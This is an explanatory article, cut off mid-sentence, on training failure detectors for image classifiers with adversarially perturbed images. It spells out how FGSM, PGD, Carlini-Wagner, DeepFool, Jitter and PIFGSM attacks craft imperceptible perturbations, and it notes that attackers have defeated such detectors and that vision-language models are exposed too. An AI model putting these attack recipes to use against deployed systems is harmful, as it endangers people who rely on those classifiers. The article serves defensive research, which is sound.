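# Training failure detectors for image classifiers on small adversarial perturbations

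## Why a detector of mistakes lacks mistakes to learn from

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". A failure detector is a second program that predicts, for each picture, whether the classifier's answer is wrong, so that a hospital or a carmaker could send doubtful cases to a person or a backup system. The most obvious way to train a detector is on many right and wrong answers, but a good classifier makes few mistakes. Several research groups have therefore used adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly, using knowledge of the classifier, so that it gets them wrong. Researchers can produce almost any number of these mistakes, but they are artificial, so the method's value depends on whether a detector trained on them recognises failures that happen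 without an attacker.

### The base classifier and its confidence

The detector has to find the mistakes of a base classifier, whose weights stay frozen. Most of the classifier's layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer turns the features into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "frog" become probabilities of roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier answers "cat", with a softmax confidence of 84%.

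Softmax confidence is the simplest failure score, since low confidence suggests a mistake. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified 4.96% of the test images, and it was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen mistake 93% of the time. Its confidence in the mistakes still averaged 80%, so confidence is better for ranking images than for estimating the chance that an answer is right.

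Ten years later, confidence is still the standard score. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared it with methods from four research communities and found it the best overall. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still use it as the baseline, but they also work out what information it discards. In one common network, the 768 features can change slightly in 767 independent directions without changing the confidence, to a first approximation. A trained detector could use some of that discarded information if it had enough mistakes to learn from.

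### Wrong, unfamiliar and attacked

A failure detector predicts whether a base classifier has classified an image correctly. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, the most direct study of the method, Han and Zhang (2025) call the base classifier the "mentee" and the detector the "mentor". The mentor's target is 1 if the mentee's answer matches the image's true class and 0 otherwise. Some targets change if the mentee is replaced, because a different classifier gets different images wrong.

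Out-of-distribution detection and attack detection are related to failure detection, but neither depends on the classifier's answer. Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that do not resemble the training data, and attack detection identifies images that someone has tampered with. In some clear cases, each gives a different result from failure detection, though either can look like a substitute because classifiers do worse on strange and tampered images.

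Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps. At the strongest setting, the accuracy of their ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, fell from 93.7% to 37.9%, yet it still classified one badly overexposed cat correctly. An out-of-distribution detector should reject this image, but a failure detector that rejects it has raised a false alarm. The same network misclassified an ordinary, unaltered frog, which a failure detector should reject and an out-of-distribution detector should accept. Han and Zhang found that some of their attacks failed, leaving the classifier's answer correct. An attack detector should still flag those images, but a failure detector should accept them.

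Guérin and colleagues also measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss. They knew where every image came from, so they could simulate such a detector, and they ran it on ordinary test images mixed with images of foreign classes. In the median experiment it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed a larger share when brightened, blurred, pixelated or attacked images replaced the foreign classes. Shin and Kim report that scores designed for out-of-distribution detection consistently do worse than softmax confidence at finding misclassified images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection for landing aircraft, accordingly assigns unfamiliar inputs and model errors to separate monitors.

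### How few mistakes there are

Han and Zhang used a ResNet50, a deeper relative of the ResNet-34, to classify the standard test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes, where the public validation set serves as the test set). They trained the detector on 70% of these images and tested it on the rest. The classifier's accuracy therefore determined how many natural mistakes the detector had to learn from.

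| Collection | Test images | ResNet50 accuracy | Mistakes | Mistakes in the 70% training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 96.98% | 302 | about 211 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 84.54% | 1,546 | about 1,080 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 76.13% | about 11,900 | about 8,400 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector has about 211 of the classifier's mistakes to learn from, alongside nearly 6,800 correct answers. Ordinary training on such a mixture favours a detector that always predicts "right", so Han and Zhang filled half of each training batch with wrong answers. This balances the batches but adds no new mistakes. Each mistake appears about 32 times for every pass through the correctly classified images, and a large network can memorise 211 images.

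On ImageNet, by contrast, the classifier is wrong on almost a quarter of the images, so thousands of mistakes are left for training even after the split. Han and Zhang count 3,577 mistakes in the other 30%, which is consistent with that error rate. The shortage therefore depends on the task and is worst where the classifier is most accurate. But even ImageNet has only about eight mistakes per class in the training share, against 21 for CIFAR-10, because it has a hundred times as many classes.

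The classifier's own training images supply few mistakes, even though they usually far outnumber the test images, because a modern network fits them almost perfectly. The ResNet-34 of Guérin and colleagues got only 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong (99.746% accuracy), compared with about 630 of the 10,000 test images (93.7% accuracy). The few training mistakes were also unusual. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, many of them lay far outside the compact clusters formed by correctly classified training images.

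The training images that the network classifies correctly are a problem as well. At the test error rate, the network would have misclassified about 3,150 of those 50,000 images if it had not trained on them. By that estimate, about 3,000 images are labeled "right" only because the network has already fitted them. A detector trained on these labels learns to predict that the classifier is right on the kind of image the classifier tends to get wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports a related failure, in which an out-of-distribution method that relied on misclassified training images stopped working on handwritten digits once training accuracy had risen and few such images remained.

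Another option is to hold some images back from the classifier and collect its mistakes on those. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) tried this with ConfidNet, a small network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class. They compared training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data with training it on the classifier's training images. The handwritten-digit classifiers were more than 97% accurate, so a tenth of the 60,000 images holds fewer than 180 mistakes. With the simpler of the two digit classifiers, ConfidNet's score for finding errors (the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better) was 57.34% when trained on the classifier's training images and 33.41% when trained on the held-out images.

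On CIFAR-100 the score rose slightly, from 73.68% to 73.85%. The classifier was right on 95.56% of its training images but only 65.96% of the held-out ones, so a held-out set of 5,000 would supply about 1,700 mistakes, nearly as many as the other 45,000 images. Holding back more images would give the detector more mistakes to learn from but would make the classifier worse.

### Natural failures and how to score their detection

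A detector in use has to catch more than ordinary test mistakes. A natural failure is any mistake that no attacker caused. The simplest kind is the in-domain error, a mistake on an unaltered image from the same source as the training data. Such an image need not look unusual. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, compared misclassified CIFAR-100 test images with training images and found no obvious visible difference.

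A corruption error is a classifier's mistake on an image degraded by noise, blur or a similar effect that was not designed to fool it. The image still has a correct class. Jaeger and colleagues treat corruption as one kind of covariate shift, a category that also includes scans from a different clinic and unseen breeds of a known animal.

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data, and the classifier may or may not misclassify it. If the object belongs to none of the classifier's classes, though, the classifier must be wrong, so detecting novelty and detecting failure become the same task. Terminology varies between papers. In Han and Zhang's main experiments, "out-of-domain" errors are errors on corrupted images.

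Three metrics recur in the experiments. Suppose a detector gives each of ten images a failure score, where a higher score means the classifier's prediction is more likely wrong, and flags every image that scores above 0.5.

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure score | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
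| Classifier's answer | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| Flagged? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Plain accuracy is misleading here because the detector is correct on seven of the ten images, while one that never flags anything is correct on eight. **Balanced accuracy** averages the accuracy on correctly classified images (6 of 8, or 75%) and on misclassified images (1 of 2, or 50%), which gives the detector 62.5%. The one that never flags anything gets 50%, the same as guessing.

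**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen mistake has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen correct answer. The table contains 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one mistake and one correct answer. Image A outscores all eight correct images and image D outscores six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%. Guessing again gives 50%. The balanced accuracy is only 62.5% because the threshold is badly placed. Moving it to 0.35 would raise the balanced accuracy to 87.5% without changing any scores.

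**FPR95** is the share of negatives wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the positives, and lower is better. If mistakes are the positives and there are only two, the threshold has to catch both. It must drop far enough to flag D, which also flags B and C by mistake, so the FPR95 is 2 of the 8 correct predictions, or 25%.

Papers differ in which images they count as positives. *Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021) uses the mistakes, Jaeger and colleagues use the correct answers, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the in-distribution images. If correct answers are the positives, the detector in the table has to accept all eight of them and also accepts D, one of the two mistakes, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 50%. AUROC does not change when the classes are swapped, so it is safer for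 comparing papers.

### Manufacturing the missing mistakes

Corbière and colleagues ended their 2019 paper by proposing to generate errors artificially, citing adversarial training as an example to follow. Besnier and colleagues did this for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They pointed out that attacks can produce as many wrong answers as a detector needs to balance the right ones, even if the network is nearly perfect on its training images. Han and Zhang applied the idea to classifiers that label whole images. Without an attack, about 211 of their 7,000 CIFAR-10 training images are misclassified, and an attack that always succeeded would raise that to all 7,000. Most of their attacks have a default perturbation bound of 1/255, which means that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by more than one step of an 8-bit image.

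Glare or noise can also cause many mistakes, as with the overexposed CIFAR-10 images, but only by making the picture visibly worse. A perturbation of one step leaves the picture looking the same, and in that respect the mistake it causes resembles an in-domain error.

A detector may do well on attacked images only because it picks up traces of the attack. Natural failures carry no such traces, so it may miss them. The way to check is to measure transfer, meaning the detector's performance on kinds of failure it did not train on.

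Earlier evidence is mixed on whether ordinary test mistakes, adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs resemble one another. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Shao and colleagues, scores computed from the logits reliably detected ordinary mistakes but not the other two kinds. The three had more in common one layer earlier in the network, where a statistical model of the features tended to assign low probability to all of them. A detector trained on one kind might therefore recognise another.

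## How small perturbations produce mistakes on demand

Researchers have known since 2013 that a slight change to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a class they chose. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich", though a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

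Random changes to an image cause far fewer mistakes than tailored changes of similar size. In one small network for handwritten digits, tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made the network misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no mistakes on the same images, and noise of size 0.3 caused mistakes on 5% of them.

### Why many tiny changes add up

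Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear score. Suppose a classifier chooses between "cat" and "dog" by multiplying each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". If an attacker adds a change ηᵢ to each pixel value, the score changes by the sum of all the products wᵢηᵢ. When no change may exceed ε, the attacker lowers the score most by moving every pixel value by the full ε, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. The score then falls by

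ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A 224 × 224 colour image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.001 and ε is 1/255. Changing one value by ε then shifts the score by about 0.000004, which is negligible. Changing all of them by ε in the harmful direction shifts it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255, or about 0.59.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the contributions cancel. With weights that all have size 0.001, the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255, or about 0.0015, which is 388 times smaller than the aligned shift, where every change pushes the output in the same direction. The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number, so the gap widens as images get larger.

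Moving each value by one step of an 8-bit image shifts the lead by 0.59, which changes the answer only if "cat" was ahead by less than that. With logits of 4 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", the lead is 2, and an attacker with these weights would need to move each value by about 3.4 steps. A tight perturbation bound therefore produces mistakes mainly on images already fairly near the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another.

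Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the linear explanation. Their objection, as summarised by Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, is that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the shift need not grow relative to the score. Tanay and Griffin also constructed classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In their account, adversarial examples arise when a classifier learns a boundary that is tilted towards the region where real images lie and so passes very close to them. Both sides accept the arithmetic above but disagree about why the lead is so often small enough for the shift to overcome, which depends on what the classifier has learned as well as on the size of the image.

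### How far the linear picture holds in deep networks

Many deep networks consist of linear layers joined by a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is not linear overall, but it divides image space into regions, and within each region the logits change at a constant rate. The linear argument is useful if the rate of change at the original image also predicts how the logits change some distance away.

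Over short distances, a classifier's logits often change almost linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the logits of a digit classifier as they moved an image in an adversarial direction. The curves consisted of nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version, for digits and for CIFAR-10. The logit of the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

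*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) nevertheless rejects the assumption that the network is linear around an image. Its exact calculations show that the line from an image to its adversarial version passes through many linear regions, usually more than a line in a random direction does. The two findings are compatible because many short pieces with similar slopes can still be nearly straight overall, and a correlation of 0.9 allows for many small bends.

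The gradient becomes less reliable over longer distances. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that some adversarial perturbations point partly against the direction given by the linear argument, and that the match with that direction worsened as the perturbations grew. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that single-step attacks on ImageNet produced error rates of about 63% to 69% for every bound between 2 and 32 brightness levels. If the network were linear, a perturbation sixteen times as large would have produced a much higher error rate.

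### FGSM and PGD: raising the loss

The attacks below are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier's weights. This works for training a failure detector because its developers usually have the base classifier. The developers also need the true class of each image, because the attack has to move the classifier's prediction away from that class.

Most attacks work by raising the classifier's loss, J(x, y), on an image x whose true class is y. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class. If that probability is 84%, the loss is about 0.17, and it rises without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss would rise as each pixel value increases. The procedure that calculates gradients with respect to the network's weights during training can also calculate this one.

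Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which applies the linear argument directly:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by a fixed amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. It needs only one gradient calculation, but it has no stopping rule, so it applies the full change even when half would be enough. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images, FGSM made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of the test set, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

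Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, so it can follow the bends that a single step ignores. In the version that Mądry and colleagues popularised, it starts from a random point within the bound and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size. The projection Π returns any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original to the edge of the allowed range.

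When Mądry and colleagues attacked an image, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, and it ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses. An image therefore has many adversarial versions, so someone building a detector can generate several from one original.

PGD keeps raising the loss after the classifier's prediction has become wrong. With a large bound, the image ends up far past the decision boundary, where the classifier is highly confident in the wrong class. A bound of 1/255 leaves little room for this. If the result is stored as an ordinary 8-bit image, each pixel value can change by at most one step, so the image may barely cross the boundary or not reach it.

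### Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool: the smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Instead of fixing the size of the change and maximising the damage, their attack looks for the smallest change δ that causes a mistake. It measures size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest hardly move. In the form that accepts any wrong class, the attack minimises

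‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f = max(z₁ − z₂, −κ).

Here z₁ is the logit of the true class and z₂ is the highest logit of any other class. While the classifier is right, z₁ is larger than z₂ and f is positive, so the attack lowers f by narrowing the gap. Carlini and Wagner normally set κ to 0. Then f stops falling once z₂ reaches z₁, and the attack can only reduce the size of the change. The image settles at the boundary or just past it. Two tied classes can have at most 50% probability each, so the mistake has low confidence. A larger κ requires the wrong class to win by a margin, which produces confident mistakes but requires a larger change.

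The constant c sets how much the attack prioritises causing a mistake over keeping the change small. In tests on digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while values above 1 always worked but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran a binary search for c on each image, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps. Han and Zhang fixed c at 1.0 for all images, which takes much less computation but no longer guarantees that the change is nearly minimal.

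Storing a perturbed image in 8 bits rounds each pixel value, which erases any change of less than half a step and can undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner repaired the affected images by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and this never failed. In their most extreme example, they made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, err by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had already found a faster way to the boundary. Let g(x) be the lead of the classifier's current answer over one rival class. If g were linear, the shortest route to a tie would be

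r = −g(x) · ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖².

DeepFool calculates this step for every rival class, takes the shortest, and repeats the calculation from the new point until the predicted class changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the decision boundary. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds.

On GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's average change was 0.19% of the size of the image. FGSM needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much, to fool the network on 90% of images. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image, ten times as long as FGSM.

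### Jitter and PIFGSM: varying the class and the pattern

An attack that can succeed with any wrong label tends to produce the same few confusions. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks. Most of the mistakes were within pairs such as cat and dog, car and truck, or plane and ship. A detector trained on such mistakes would get few examples from the boundaries between other classes.

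Their attack, Jitter, keeps the repeated gradient steps but replaces the loss. It first rescales the logits to a fixed range, because very large or very small logits can make the gradient useless, and converts them into probabilities p. It then maximises

‖p + noise − Y‖,

where Y is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. The standard loss depends only on the probability of the true class, so noise on the other classes would have no effect on it. This distance depends on every class, and fresh noise at each step pushes the search towards different wrong answers. On one defended network, rescaling alone cut accuracy under attack from 52.34% to 18.29%. The distance loss lowered it to 18.13%, and the noise to 7.54%.

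Once the classifier errs, Jitter divides the distance by the size of the perturbation and accepts a new version of the image only if the classifier still gets it wrong. This favours smaller changes, and across the experiments Jitter's perturbations were on average 2.85 times smaller than those of earlier losses. A more decisive mistake also raises the ratio, so Jitter does not force the image back to the boundary.

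*Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced PIFGSM, which spreads the perturbation over patches to fool networks whose weights the attacker does not know. Gao and colleagues chose patches because, although different networks rely on different parts of an image, those parts usually consist of neighbouring pixels.

An ordinary attack with T steps can use a step size of ε/T, which reaches the bound exactly at the end. PIFGSM multiplies this step by a factor β, so some pixels reach the bound early. With ten steps and β = 5, for example, each step covers half of ε, and a pixel that keeps moving in one direction has used up its allowance after two. PGD would discard any further movement. PIFGSM records the excess C and passes it to the surrounding pixels:

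xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + β(ε/T) · sign(∇ₓJ) + γ · sign(W ∗ C)).

The operation W ∗ C gives each pixel the average excess of its neighbours, γ sets how strongly that average changes the pixel, and Clip enforces the bound. This produces a blotchy pattern over the whole image, whereas the local attacks of Besnier and colleagues alter only a region of a street scene. PIFGSM has no stopping rule, so it can push an image as far into a wrong class as the bound allows. Gao and colleagues illustrated it with a bound of 16 brightness steps, but Han and Zhang's default is one step.

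### How confident the resulting mistakes are

*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) measured how well softmax confidence separates successful attacks from ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 95.0% for DeepFool and 89.5% for FGSM. The network's average confidence in DeepFool's mistakes was only 54.0%, close to the tie expected when an attack stops as soon as the predicted class changes. The AUROC was 14.4% for the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start). The network was usually more confident in these mistakes than in its answers on ordinary images, so a detector based on confidence would have done better with its scores reversed.

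The logits contained information that the probabilities did not. For a digit classifier, the largest logit averaged 16.5 on correctly classified images, 10.8 after the iterative attack and 3.4 after DeepFool. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so confidence can be high even when all the logits are low. Low logits could help a detector find attacked images, but they would help it find natural failures only if natural failures also lower the logits.

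In Han and Zhang's ImageNet results, confidence also helped to detect mistakes under some attacks but not others. They treated every answer with confidence above 70% as correct and averaged the results over several attack strengths. For their ResNet50, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on unaltered images and 70.0% on Carlini-Wagner images, but it was close to guessing for PGD (50.3%), Jitter (50.4%) and PIFGSM (53.6%). For a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a set of small patches, balanced accuracy on Jitter images was only 38.8%, because wrong answers had confidence above 70% more often than right ones.

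The choice of attack determines what kind of mistake a detector learns from. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool mostly produce low-confidence mistakes near the decision boundary, which softmax confidence can often already detect. PGD can produce high-confidence mistakes, which softmax confidence misses. Natural failures include both kinds, and many are high-confidence.

### How vulnerable image classifiers remain

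Han and Zhang's 2025 experiments show that ordinary classifiers still fail under such changes, though far from always. Their totals for the 15,000 held-out ImageNet images are below.

| Images | ResNet50 mistakes | ViT mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3,577 (23.8%) | 2,786 (18.6%) |
| PGD | 5,398 (36.0%) | 7,975 (53.2%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 5,233 (34.9%) | 5,167 (34.4%) |
| Jitter | 4,533 (30.2%) | 6,186 (41.2%) |

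The ViT is the more accurate network on unaltered images, but PGD nearly tripled its mistakes. Han and Zhang do not say which of the two classifiers each attacked image was made to fool, so some of these figures may understate the effect of a direct attack. They also did not test vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. Many of those models contain a vision transformer, and an attacker who has the weights can calculate gradients through it in the same way, but the table does not show how often their answers would change.

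Training a classifier on adversarial examples can make it more resistant to them. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to reduce a digit classifier's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The protection is partial on harder images. Schwinn and colleagues ran Jitter against 19 CIFAR-10 classifiers that were meant to withstand attacks, and even the best misclassified more than a third of the test images. In an earlier test with another attack, the 17 strongest classifiers all failed on the same 2,471 of the 10,000 images and all succeeded on another 3,319. A resistant base classifier would give a detector fewer artificial mistakes to train on at a given perturbation bound, and those mistakes would come disproportionately from certain classes, such as birds, cats, deer and dogs.

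## How a detector is trained on attacked images

The developers start with a trained base classifier and keep its weights frozen. They take labelled images that the classifier did not train on, attack each one, and run the attacked versions through the classifier. They record whether each answer matches the image's true class. They then train a second network, the failure detector, to predict whether the classifier's answer is right. The true class is unknown when the detector is in use, so the detector must make this prediction without it.

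Han and Zhang kept every altered version of a photograph in the same split, training or test, as the original. Otherwise the detector could be trained on one attacked version of a cat photograph and tested on another, and it could score well by memorizing that the classifier tends to misclassify that photograph.

Attacking the classifier's own training images is a worse way to collect mistakes for the detector than attacking new images, because the classifier has already fitted the training images. Some of them would probably withstand an attack that succeeds on similar new images, so the detector would learn to overestimate the classifier's robustness.

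The record includes whether the classifier erred on the attacked image, but not whether the attack caused the error. An attack that raises the loss rarely corrects a mistake, so the ResNet50 probably also misclassifies the clean versions of about two-thirds of the ImageNet images it gets wrong under PGD. The ResNet50 is far more accurate on CIFAR-10, so mistakes that predate the attack make up a much smaller part of the detector's training data there.

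### Two ways to label the images

Developers can label images by whether someone has attacked them or by whether the classifier gets them wrong. Four images show the difference.

| Image | Attacked? | Classifier's answer | Label: attacked or clean | Label: wrong or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a cat | no | "cat" | clean | right |
| B, a cat | no | "dog" | clean | wrong |
| C, a truck | yes | "truck" | attacked | right |
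| D, a truck | yes | "car" | attacked | wrong |

Suppose a detector responds only to the noise that an attack leaves behind. It flags the two attacked images, C and D. With the "attacked or clean" labels, it is correct on all four images. With the "wrong or right" labels, it misses B, a clean image that the classifier gets wrong, and raises a false alarm on C, an attacked image that the classifier gets right. A perfect failure detector flags B and D, so it is correct on all four images with the "wrong or right" labels but on only two with the "attacked or clean" labels.

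In 2017, Metzen and colleagues labeled images "attacked" or "clean" because they wanted to detect attacks. They froze a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, made an attacked copy of every image in its training set, and trained a small side network to tell the copies from the originals. People could not see the changes, but the side network was more than 80% accurate against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. The classifier also misclassified 8.7% of the unaltered test images, which the side network was supposed to label "clean".

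These results show that attacks leave patterns regular enough for a network to learn. The patterns also differ between attacks. On ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on FGSM images was 89% accurate on new FGSM images and their originals, but only 61% accurate when the images were attacked with one version of DeepFool instead.

Han and Zhang used the "wrong or right" labels. When they trained a detector on an attack, they used only attacked images, such as C and D. All of these images contain noise, so a detector that flags every noisy image is correct on D but wrong on C. The detector has to learn some other difference between the images that fool the classifier and those that do not.

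This method needs an attack that sometimes fails. With the bound of 1/255, PGD left most of the ResNet50's answers on ImageNet correct, so the detector had plenty of both correct and incorrect answers to learn from. A much stronger attack would leave few correct ones.

The problem would return if the training set left out the failed attacks and added clean images. With only images like A and D, the noise recogniser and the perfect failure detector would both be correct on every image, so training would not favour either. Aigrain and Detyniecki's training set came close to this. They kept only the attacked images that the classifier got wrong, and trained the detector to distinguish these and other altered or foreign images from 5,000 ordinary ones.

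*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) trained detectors for vision-language models, which relate images to text, on a mix of clean, corrupted and attacked images. It labelled an image "Correct" whenever the model classified it correctly, even after an attack. Noise alone therefore doesn't determine the label, but a detector can still use it as a clue if the model misclassifies attacked images more often than clean ones.

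Even if every training image has been attacked, the images may contain traces that reveal the label. Jitter, for example, favours smaller changes once the classifier errs, so weaker noise could indicate a successful attack. PIFGSM has no stopping rule and treats successes and failures more similarly, which should leave fewer such traces for the detector to exploit.

Attackers who knew about detectors of this kind have defeated them. The aim here is therefore to catch accidental failures. A detector that does so may still offer little protection against a deliberate attack.

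### What the detector can see

A detector can read the image, the classifier's logits, or its activations, which are the numbers that the classifier's inner layers compute.

Han and Zhang's detector takes only the image as input, so once trained it can run without access to the classifier. It may also use features that the classifier ignores. In one ImageNet photograph of a baseball, maps of the regions that most influenced each network showed that the classifier relied on the background and the detector on the ball's stitches. This is a single example, but it illustrates why a separate network might not share the classifier's weaknesses. The disadvantages are that running a second full-sized network takes more computation, and that it is difficult to predict another network's response from the image alone.

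Logits take much less compute to read. Aigrain and Detyniecki used a network of just three layers with 128 units each. How much information the logits carry depends on the number of classes. A vision transformer with 768 features and ten classes has only ten logits, so its features can change in at least 758 independent directions without changing any logit. Shin and Kim point out that with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the logits can preserve all the information in the 768 features, and information is lost only when the logits are reduced to a single softmax confidence.

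Activations contain the most information about what the classifier is doing, and in one experiment, removing them hurt the detector far more than removing the image. Besnier and colleagues built a detector for street scenes that took both as input, and tested it on scenes with animals pasted in. Its FPR95 was 54.2% with both inputs, 57.0% without the image, and 81.3% without the activations. They ran this comparison before adding attacks to the training, so the detector had few mistakes to learn from.

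Ma and colleagues got a different result with CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. They compared SuperMentor, Han and Zhang's best image-only detector, with several detectors that take CLIP's activations as input. One used the activations directly. The others first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as 49,152 numbers. Most of these numbers are zero or close to it, and many correspond to recognisable concepts such as "pool table". These detectors used only the 300 largest numbers. The table gives each detector's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

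| What the detector reads | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone (SuperMentor) | 91.7% | 80.6% | 77.6% |
| Activations, read directly | 77.6% | 68.2% | 64.6% |
| Sparse features, autoencoder frozen | 82.1% | 73.4% | 70.2% |
| Sparse features, autoencoder tuned to predict failures | 93.9% | 85.6% | 81.4% |

The detector did better with the activations than with the image, but only after Ma and colleagues had tuned the autoencoder for the task. Access to the activations was therefore not enough, and how the detector used them mattered more. The amount of training data may also help explain the conflict with the street-scene result. Besnier and colleagues had only 367 training images for that comparison, and a detector given only the image probably needs many examples to learn how the classifier behaves. Ma and colleagues trained and tested on the same three kinds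 of image (clean, corrupted and attacked), so their table does not show which input is best for recognising an unfamiliar kind of failure.

Much of the information in a classifier's activations duplicates its confidence. Shin and Kim measured how unusual an image's activations were compared with either all training images or only those in the predicted class. Comparing within the predicted class raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used activations alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined each score with softmax confidence.

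A detector that uses activations can also be hard to train. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, treated the activations at five depths of a ResNet50 as a signal and looked for unusual frequencies. Training began with natural mistakes, then added rotated, shifted and noisy images, and added FGSM and PGD images only after 20 epochs (passes through the training data), because starting with attacks made training unstable. Three runs that differed only in their random starting point reached AUROCs of 96.2%, 90.9% and 50.0% on natural CIFAR-10 mistakes, the last no better than guessing. The comparison with other methods is also doubtful, because softmax confidence scored only 50.5% in this experiment, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel had measured 93% on CIFAR-10 with another network.

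### The design of Han and Zhang's detector

The main part of Han and Zhang's detector (ICML 2025), called the backbone, is either a ResNet50 or a ViT already trained to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Training on the new task then adjusts the backbone's weights. The backbone turns the image into features and passes them to two small networks, called heads, which share no weights.

One head predicts whether the classifier is right. If *p* is the probability it gives to "right", and *c* is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, its loss is the logistic loss

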